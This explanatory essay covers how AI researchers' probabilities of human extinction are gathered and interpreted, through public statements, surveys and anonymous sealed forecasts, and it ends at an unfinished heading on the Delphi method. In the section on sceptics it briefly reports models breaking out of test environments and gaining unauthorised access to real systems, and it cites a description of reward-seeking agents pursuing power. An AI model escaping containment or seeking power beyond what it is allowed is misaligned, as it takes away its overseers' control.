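# How AI Researchers' Estimates of Human Extinction Are Collected, from Public Statements to Anonymous Written Forecasts

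## What an extinction estimate is and why people ask for one

An extinction estimate is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill every human. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

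People inside and outside AI laboratories took the figure differently. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But a passenger who heard the same number from an aircraft maker's head of safety would refuse to board. Judging either reaction requires knowing what a probability means for an event that can happen only once.

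### Degrees of belief and frequencies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives everyday examples such as the claims that a radium atom has a roughly 0.0004 probability of decaying within a year and that the Democrats will probably win the next election. The radium figure is a frequency, a share of many similar cases, and a physicist can check it by counting, since about four out of 10,000 atoms should decay in a year. The election happens only once. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* points out that someone who accepts only frequencies has nothing rigorous to say about whether Hillary Clinton would win the presidency, as the question stood in June 2016. People still gave odds and changed them with the polls. If a market moves from 60% to 80% in a week, the change is mostly in the traders' confidence, since it seems unlikely that any real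 chance in the world swings so fast.

An extinction estimate of 10% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident one person is, on a scale from 0 to 100%, that humans will go extinct. It isn't an observed frequency, because nobody has a count of the civilisations that built advanced AI and how many of them died out. A base rate (how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call a reference class) may still inform the estimate.

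Betting gives a degree of belief a practical meaning. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and nothing otherwise, believes in rain to degree 30%. If it rains on about thirty of a hundred days for which that person says 30%, the forecasts are also well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

A bet that pays out only if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because no winner would survive to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* raise a related difficulty, which is that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event nobody can verify. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around part of the problem by paying first in a bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon end the world. As Caplan explained in *My End-of-the-World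 Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is his probability that the world ends before repayment is due. If a dollar in 2030 were worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he would gain at any *p* above 50%. With interest at 2% a year above inflation over the thirteen years, the break-even point falls to about 35%. At 5.5% it falls to roughly zero, because ordinary saving would double the money. Caplan regarded the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

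Caplan has since found a second taker, Greg Colburn, as he reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Colburn received $250 and must repay $500 on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run and interest at 2%, the bet breaks even for someone who puts the risk of extinction at about 46%. Someone who puts it at 10% should decline, since a fair repayment for them would be about $278, leaving interest aside. So a person can refuse these terms and still hold a belief that most people would find alarming. Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. That is a fair challenge to people who think extinction is very likely and very near, but a weak one to everybody else.

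### Extinction, disempowerment and "doom"

*Extinction* here means the death of all humans. A disaster that kills nine people in ten is not extinction. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good, for instance because AI systems run the world and nobody can take back control. *Existential catastrophe* is the broadest term and covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment.

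Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so a person's probability of existential catastrophe cannot be lower than their probability of extinction over the same period and under the same assumptions. Suppose someone gives 5% to extinction, 10% to survival under permanent disempowerment and 3% to some other permanent ruin, such as a human dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 18% for existential catastrophe. A reporter could accurately print 5% as the person's estimate of extinction or 18% as their estimate of existential catastrophe.

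*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* found that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A collapse from which the survivors eventually rebuild is neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe in the sense above, but many people would still call it doom.

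The vagueness of "doom" can hide what people disagree about. In the discussion under a post by King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a reader imagined two people who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and announces 90%, while Bob counts only death and announces 5%, adding that AI is worth the risk. They seem to disagree about what will happen, although they agree, and they never discuss their actual disagreement about whether having the technology would justify losing control.

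### What a complete estimate includes

To compare a percentage with their own estimate, a reader needs to know what outcome it refers to, the time horizon, the conditions assumed, and whose belief it is.

The 2017 bet shows how carefully the outcome must be defined. Under its terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so permanent disempowerment counts as survival. He also technically wins if someone who wanted to end the world uses an AI they control to do so, which means the cause matters as well as the result. Another of King's readers asked how non-AI disasters fit in, and King conceded that one person might report a high p(doom) because they worry about bioterrorism, while a listener assumes the estimate is about AI.

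The *time horizon* is the period the estimate covers. It might be ten years, the rest of the century, or unlimited. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Someone can estimate 2% by 2030 and 20% by 2100 without contradiction.

An estimate may depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. A *conditional estimate* assumes that something else happens first, most often that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across nearly all mental work. Someone may think that extinction this century has a 20% chance if AGI arrives and a negligible chance if it does not. If they also think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, their unconditional estimate is about 10% (0.5 × 20%), so they could report the same opinion as either 20% or 10%. Speakers also differ on whether they assume that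 governments and companies will try to prevent extinction, and many don't say.

A researcher who gives an estimate may be speaking for a laboratory, for a profession or only for himself. Even a personal estimate can be ambiguous because, as King mentions, a person's inside view can differ from their final view. A researcher who follows her own arguments might reach an inside view of 40%, then settle on a final view of 15% after considering that equally informed colleagues are unconvinced. She could honestly report either number.

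Hubinger's statement meets this standard fairly well. He named the outcome (AI kills all humans) and the horizon (a decade), and he marked the view as personal. But he stated no conditions, and "above 10%" gives only a lower bound, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was less specific when he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Listeners had to guess which outcome he meant, by when, and under what conditions.

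Anyone reporting a group's estimates also has to choose how to summarise them. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of people, here 100 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the most worried person lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the median stays at 5% but the mean drops to 8%, though the other four haven't changed their minds. Both summaries are valid, and giving extreme answers their full weight, as the mean does, may be appropriate if the most worried person knows something the others don't. But the headline "experts see a 20% risk" would describe the original group poorly, because four of the five gave a lower figure.

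### From forum shorthand to a public question

The term p(doom), which imitates a probability formula, began as shorthand among AI researchers and the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to careful reasoning. By May 2009, a sceptical commenter on the movement's forum, LessWrong, was using it to ask why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent researchers began to warn about AI.

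In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on long-term risks and doomsday scenarios. His *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms". *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (Axios, 2023) reports, citing people in the room, that he began by asking all the participants for their p(doom). Answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer later declined to give his own.

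A day after the forum, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced the term to general readers as new tech slang and explained it as a score out of 100. The writer's own score was "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on that scale, but a reader used to probabilities between 0 and 1 would take it to mean 5%.

By January 2024 King wanted people to stop using the term "p(doom)". He thought that it was ambiguous, that some people gave a high number to show which side they were on, and that opponents found the practice easy to mock. He did not object to probabilities themselves. He advised naming the specific event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and using ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else.

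Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that people make forecasts of any kind for several reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and that only some forecasts are meant to help people decide what to do. He doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He gives the example of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking what form it would take. Their forecast could have been exactly right without helping them foresee laptops. A p(doom) figure similarly leaves out what form the catastrophe would take, and a 10% risk from engineered viruses calls for different precautions than a 10% risk from an AI that escapes control.

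Still, decision-makers need to know how likely a risk is, and words alone don't make that clear. Two advisers can both call a risk "real" when one means a chance of one in ten and the other one in a million, and those beliefs would justify very different spending and laws. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure journalists quote perhaps more than any other, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess, Axios reported. A listener can still learn from a guess roughly how worried the speaker is, but much depends on how the questioner obtained it.

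### Four ways of collecting estimates

*Elicitation* is researchers' term for asking someone for a probability and recording the answer. The evidence on AI and extinction comes from four kinds of elicitation, which differ in who answers, who sees the answer and whether anyone rewards accuracy.

| Method | Who answers | Who sees the answer | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | People whom interviewers seek out, or who volunteer a number | Everyone, with the speaker's name | None |
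| Anonymous written forecasts | People at a particular panel or meeting | The audience or readers, without names | Usually none |
| Surveys | Those on a large list of researchers who choose to reply | The organisers; the public sees totals | None |
| Forecasting tournaments | Forecasters and specialists whom the organisers recruit | The organisers, and often fellow participants | Usually prizes or scores |

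People with strong views may be the keenest to speak. In a survey, this can produce *non-response bias*, the error that arises when those who reply differ from those who do not. Employees who are named alongside their answers also have to consider their employer and their reputation. Participants at Schumer's forum also risked *anchoring*, which happens when a number someone has already heard influences the number they give. An *anonymous forecast*, which the organisers publish without the forecaster's name, relieves the pressure from employer and reputation but does not reduce anchoring. The remedy for anchoring is a *sealed forecast*, which each person writes down and closes before hearing anyone else's.

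The hardest part is rewarding accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory method when the prediction is the death of all humans. Tournament organisers therefore recruit *superforecasters*, people with an accurate record on short-range questions, or add questions about smaller events that will have an answer within a few years. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of increasing size, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because the smaller losses are observable and may carry some information about the larger ones.

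## Numbers that people near the frontier labs have stated in public

Most of the extinction estimates the public has heard came from people who gave them under their own names. Many of those people work or used to work at a *frontier lab*, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day. Some of their estimates are more than ten years old, but the best-known date from two days in September 2026.

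### The September 2026 statements

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The sentence gives no probability, since "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance, and Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe.

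He also saw a difference between the two companies. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel locked in a race. By his account, the fear is more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so the phrase "the people building AI" is too broad for what he saw. As Stanciuc points out, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate rather than fake, given the pressure around it.

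Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later. Speaking for his colleagues as well, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he gave his personal estimate of the chance as above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to find one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI then replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction, but that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. Collections of numerical estimates have to leave Wolfe out, although he sounds at least as worried as some of the people who gave figures.

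Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no count, but someone could test this by asking employees for a probability and recording their rank. If he is right about Anthropic, the company's history may be part of the reason. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start it, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company, as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes. Some of its most senior people are therefore there because they were already worried. The same pattern might not hold at OpenAI.

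On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI and warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

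In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together these imply about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and did not come from a precise or stable model. Semafor and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* both quoted the line about most people dying but left out the percentages, so their readers could not tell whether Christiano thought the disaster likely or merely possible.

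On the same day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

### The named estimates, traced to their speakers

The table gives the outcome as nearly as possible in each speaker's terms. A dash means that the speaker stated no horizon or condition.

| Speaker and tie to a lab | Outcome | Estimate | Horizon or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
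| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | – | 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI ends humanity | 10% to 20% | – | March 2024 |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later at Anthropic | "P(doom)", undefined | 10% to 90% | – | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | AI takeover | 22% | – | 2023 |
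| Christiano | Most humans die | 20% | Within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | 46% | Within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 |
| Christiano, by then on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Irreversible loss of control | 4%; 15% | One year; three years | September 2026 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "More like" 10% than 1% | One year | November 2026 |
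| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | Existential threat | Above 50% | – | April 2024 |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 10% "not unreasonable" | – | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio, academic | It "turns out catastrophic" | About 20% | – | 2023 |
| Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | AI takeover | About one in three | – | September 2026 |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | One in three | Ten years | October 2026 |
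| Dan Hendrycks, head of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who has advised xAI | "P(doom)", undefined | Above 80% | – | 2023 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, academic | AI wipes out humanity | 99.9% | 100 years | 2024 |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | AI threatens humanity | No number: "preposterously ridiculous" | – | 2023 |
| Marc Andreessen, investor in AI companies | AI decides to kill humanity | No number: a "category error" | – | 2023 |

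Several of these people were agreeing with a figure that somebody else had mentioned first. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, gives the exchange behind Leike's range. His interviewer's own guess was "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10% or 20%. Hinton's latest figure echoed the one Hubinger had posted the day before. Anchoring may have affected all three speakers, even if they were sincere, so counting their figures as independent estimates would be a mistake.

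Hinton has given several estimates, which differ partly because they answer different questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as suggesting that someone advising governments could reasonably use a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next twenty years. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50%. He explained then that he did not usually give the higher figure because other people thought the risk was smaller, and that allowing for everyone's opinion brought him to 10% or 20%. Both the higher number, which is his inside view, and the lower one, which is his final view, are honest, but a campaigner or a sceptic can quote whichever they prefer.

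Christiano's figures are the most careful in the table, but even they are hard to compare over time. His 2023 estimates of mass death and a ruined future count from when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, while his 2026 estimates count from the day he wrote them. Takeover and mass death are also separate outcomes, since a takeover might leave most people alive and a war fought with new weapons could kill most people without any takeover. Readers therefore can't treat the difference between the two years' numbers as a change of mind.

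His September estimate of a 4% risk over the next year is compatible with his November statement, although the latter was reported as about 10%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is a statement about order of magnitude. Measured by ratios, a sensible way to compare small probabilities, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so 4% was already closer to 10%. He had probably become more worried by November, since he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, but we can't tell how much more.

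Christiano gave other numbers in the same interview that are easy to confuse with that one. He said the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) also reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That is a forecast of a capability, and people could survive its arrival. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave a 50% chance of a disastrous end if the labs go as fast as they can, but this figure is Mowshowitz's paraphrase and has no deadline.

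Turner used the same fraction for two different outcomes within six weeks. On 14 September he wrote in the Guardian that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three, but gave no time frame in that passage. On 23 October he told a summit in India that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*. The two estimates are consistent if he thinks a takeover would come within a decade and would nearly always kill everyone. He may also have grown more worried in between. A simpler explanation is that he uses "one in three" to express a general level of alarm, which would fit his description of the figure as an intuitive judgment based on experience in AI safety. He also said that the outcome "depends on what we do next".

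Old estimates can be very misleading. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His 2023 figure is now three years old, as is Bengio's 20%. The Next Web reports that Bengio issued another extinction warning in May 2026, but its article doesn't include a number.

The views at the two ends of the range are no easier to compare. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave his 99.9% estimate around the time of an interview with Lex Fridman in 2024. It covers a hundred years, which makes it less extreme than the same figure for a decade. LeCun dismissed the threat when he spoke to the BBC in 2023, and Andreessen did so in an essay published the same month. Neither remark is a probability, so recording them as 0% adds precision that the speakers didn't give.

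The same caution applies to any chart of such figures. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a note below its collection advising care in comparing the entries directly. It groups people by whether they think outside controls can contain AI, which is probably more informative than sorting them by percentage.

### What a name adds, and who is missing

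A named estimate shows that at least one informed person is willing to be known for it. Readers can look up that person's job, ask what they meant and notice when they change their mind. Hendrycks's estimate, for example, quadrupled between his two answers, and nobody could have seen that if he had given both anonymously.

Named estimates can't establish how many colleagues agree, because the speakers choose themselves. Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives who raised the alarm within 72 hours. Nine posts would imply about 90 worried people if one in ten worried researchers is willing to post, and about 900 if only one in a hundred is. Nobody knows the true rate, and researchers who weren't worried had little reason to post.

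Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Her statement covers more than her own opinion, but people tend to talk most with colleagues who share their concerns. Hubinger, Marks, Christiano, Leike and Turner have all worked on making AI safe, and people who fear a disaster are more likely to choose that job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so this kind of self-selection is less likely to explain his view.

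In July 2026, a larger group of roughly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web. Signing a letter is less of a burden than writing a post that goes viral, so the letter probably drew in people who would never have spoken up alone. But signing did not involve giving a probability of extinction, so someone who puts it at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

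People who compile these estimates add a second layer of selection. Every researcher quoted on the If Anyone Builds It page also signed the 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so LeCun, who did not sign, could not have appeared there. The page is useful for finding out what worried experts have said, but it can't be used to estimate what share of experts are worried.

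### What the sceptics say

Some critics think human extinction from AI is implausible. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Andreessen went further, calling the idea a "category error". He argued that a machine has no reason to want anyone dead because it is not a living thing that evolution has shaped to fight for survival. Worried researchers reply that a system could be dangerous without wanting anyone dead. Christiano's statement describes AI agents trained to get as much reward as they can, which might seek power and resources to help them get it.

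Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction to Coxon a "doom loop". He said the resignation post gathered all the existing fears into one well-written tweet, and that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael also had a stake, as the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and was moving its classified work to other suppliers.

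Others complained that Coxon had offered nothing to check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told readers that Coxon was not really a whistleblower, since he revealed no non-public information about either company. This objection is strong because the main reason to pay extra attention to an insider is that he may have seen something outsiders haven't, and if he discloses nothing, readers have to take his word for it. Still, some of the relevant evidence was already public, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

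Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever technology executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her argument is about what deserves attention, and it could be right even if Hubinger's 10% is also right, so it gives a reader no reason to raise or lower that number.

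### Whether fear sells the product

A common suspicion is that a company that calls its product dangerous is really advertising how powerful it is. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", though he grants that the risk may be real. He writes that companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle work emails.

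Those last words weaken the case against the numbers. If a warning helps sales whether or not the speaker means it to, a listener can't judge the speaker's honesty from the sales. To discount Hubinger's figure, a critic would need to show that he chose it for its effect.

Some of what happened in September is hard to square with that stronger claim. Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it hoped to build, which would be an odd thing to say if he were trying to sell it. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded by demanding a pause in Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Axios found that many people read Hubinger's post as calculated fear marketing, while others read it as a serious blunder by a company weeks away from going public. Both groups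 were probably relying on what they already thought of the company.

Serazio's own research supports his argument less than it first appears to. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies advertise to customers, they evidently prefer to show everyday uses of AI, such as organising a book club. The frightening message may be meant for investors, who buy a stake in future power and don't need to like the product, but fear can also make investors sell, and Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September alarm.

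The belief also predates most of the investment in AI. In 2011, before the labs had chatbots to advertise, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance of extinction or worse from badly built AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of something like human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. People with less to gain from the labs' share prices, such as Bengio and Hinton, now give figures at least as high as those of most current employees.

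Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after only four months, and that employees must stay six before their shares become theirs to keep. He therefore gave up all of his shares, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI. Their price might rise if more people believed AI is all-powerful, but his post accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which makes that motive less likely. He could also gain attention and influence, since his post reached more than 100 million people. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes a purely financial motive unlikely, but it is not evidence that his forecast is accurate, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

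Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival. Coxon's sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity because he had already made it, while Thomas was describing a hypothetical trade.

### Whether insiders soften what they say

Coxon claimed that the distortion goes in the opposite direction. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. He named nobody, and outsiders can't hear those conversations, so for now the claim rests on his word alone. It is plausible, though, because an executive who tells a reporter that her product has a 30% chance of killing everyone may face angry customers, a frightened board and a call from a regulator.

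There is some evidence that staff feel such pressure. Marks, Wang and Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said they were writing in a personal capacity, and Christiano told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. Wang's disclaimer makes sense if she worried that readers, or her managers, would take her words for company policy, though Zeteo mocked her for claiming to speak personally while naming her current and former employers in the same post. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

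After Christiano posted *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, readers openly discussed whether his ties to OpenAI had softened it. One commented that he was using a softer tone than he otherwise would have because he was now a director. But the same reader found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that his growing alarm had outweighed any new caution. Another reader asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, when he left OpenAI in 2021. He replied that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. He added that he had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and has none now.

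So for about five years, readers of Christiano's views on AI risk, including his 2023 estimates, did not know about that promise. It may not have affected his estimates, since giving a probability of AI takeover is different from disparaging a company, but readers could not judge that for themselves. The OpenAI Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and the estimates he has given since joining are hardly favorable to it. His independence will face a harder test if he disagrees with OpenAI about a particular model.

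If employment does push estimates down, people who have left the labs or never worked at one should give higher numbers than current employees. The table roughly fits this pattern. Turner's one in three and Hinton's inside view of more than 50% are higher than Hubinger's lower bound and Amodei's 25%, and Hendrycks and Yampolskiy give higher numbers still. But the most frightened employees are also the most likely to resign, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone always spoke candidly. The estimates in the table also refer to different outcomes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for Coxon's claim and slightly stronger evidence against the idea that the labs' marketing drives the numbers.

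Money and loyalty can also push low estimates lower. LeCun was working for Meta when he called the fear ridiculous, and Andreessen invests in companies that gain from light regulation. Simon Fraser University marks the people in its chart who build or fund frontier systems, and describes this as a comment on professional constraints rather than an accusation of dishonesty. That seems the right attitude, because nearly everyone who knows enough about frontier AI to give an informed number has a job, investment or public reputation that depends on it, and excluding them would leave very few people to ask.

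Anonymity addresses several of these problems. An anonymous employee can't win followers with a frightening number or lose a promotion over it. An organiser who hands a form to everyone in a room will also hear from people like Wolfe, who had no figure ready, and from calm colleagues who would never have joined the argument on X. Anonymity prevents readers from asking a particular person what they meant, but it gives them a way to test Coxon's claim. If executives and senior researchers soften their views for the press, their unsigned estimates should be higher than the ones they give to reporters.

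## Anonymous written forecasts at panels and meetings

The easiest way to collect anonymous estimates from insiders is to have everyone at a panel or meeting silently write down a probability and hand it in unsigned. Writing in silence guards against people anchoring on each other's numbers, and anonymity lets them give unpopular answers without being identified. Psychologists have studied both protections since the 1950s, though mostly with questions far easier than whether AI will cause human extinction.

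### The sealed-envelope procedure

Suppose seven researchers are about to sit on a panel. A careful organiser would go through these steps:

1. Print the same question on seven identical cards. It should name the outcome, the horizon and any conditions, for example: "What is the probability that AI causes the death of every human before 1 January 2100, allowing for whatever you expect governments and companies to do about it?" If one panelist asks what a word means, all seven should hear the answer.
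2. Have everyone write a number before any discussion, including the chat backstage.
3. Have each person seal the card in a plain envelope, so that nobody can revise a number after the opening remarks.
4. Collect the envelopes and shuffle them.
5. Read out every number, from the lowest to the highest. Sorting them stops the audience from matching the order to the seats.
6. Discuss the numbers without asking who wrote them. The moderator can ask what a person would have to believe to write 50%, and anyone on the panel can answer.
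7. Hand out fresh cards, let people write a second number, and publish both rounds.

A phone poll that hides the results until everyone has answered works just as well, though with envelopes the whole room can see that nobody has looked at the answers.

### Why people should write first

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. A panelist who has just heard Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of extinction risk has a much better reason to move towards it, because Hinton is an expert answering the same question.

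Adjusting an estimate towards a well-informed colleague's may be sensible, but it makes the combined answers harder to interpret. If seven people reach about 10% separately, their agreement is some evidence for 10%. If one person says 10% and the other six adjust towards it, the audience has heard something closer to one opinion seven times. Leike, Musk and Hinton all gave their public figures just after somebody else had given a number, and it is no longer possible to know what each would have written without hearing it.

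In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer the same factual questions about Switzerland five times. Students who saw one another's answers between rounds gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. Someone who saw only the final round could have mistaken the similarity for a sign of knowledge.

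### Why the name should come off

A sealed card still has the forecaster's name on it unless the forecast is also anonymous. A researcher whose colleagues all talk as if the risk were 2% may write 2% herself if the moderator will read out her name with her number.

Solomon Asch, another psychologist, studied this kind of pressure in the 1950s. He put each student in a room with actors who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about which lines were equally long. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time. When the students wrote their answers privately, the rate fell to about an eighth.

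In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard ran a similar experiment that tested anonymity and writing first separately. Seating students in cubicles, where nobody knew who had given which answer, reduced the group's influence somewhat compared with seating them face to face. Having students write down their own answer before they saw anyone else's reduced it far more, even when they then threw the sheet away. Writing first therefore mattered more than anonymity for judging lines, but I would be wrong to assume the same holds for forecasts about AI.

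Judging the length of a line doesn't affect anyone's career, so the experiment probably understates how much anonymity matters to someone whose answer could upset an employer.

The committee that sets American interest rates is a closer comparison, because its members are experts with reputations to protect. In 1993 it agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after that decision and found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman once they knew outsiders would read their words.

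Those officials moved their answers towards their boss's, and doing the same at an AI company could raise or lower an estimate. If Samuel Marks is right that Anthropic's senior staff are the most worried, 1% may be the awkward answer to give there, and anonymity could lead staff to give lower numbers as well as higher ones.

### The Delphi method

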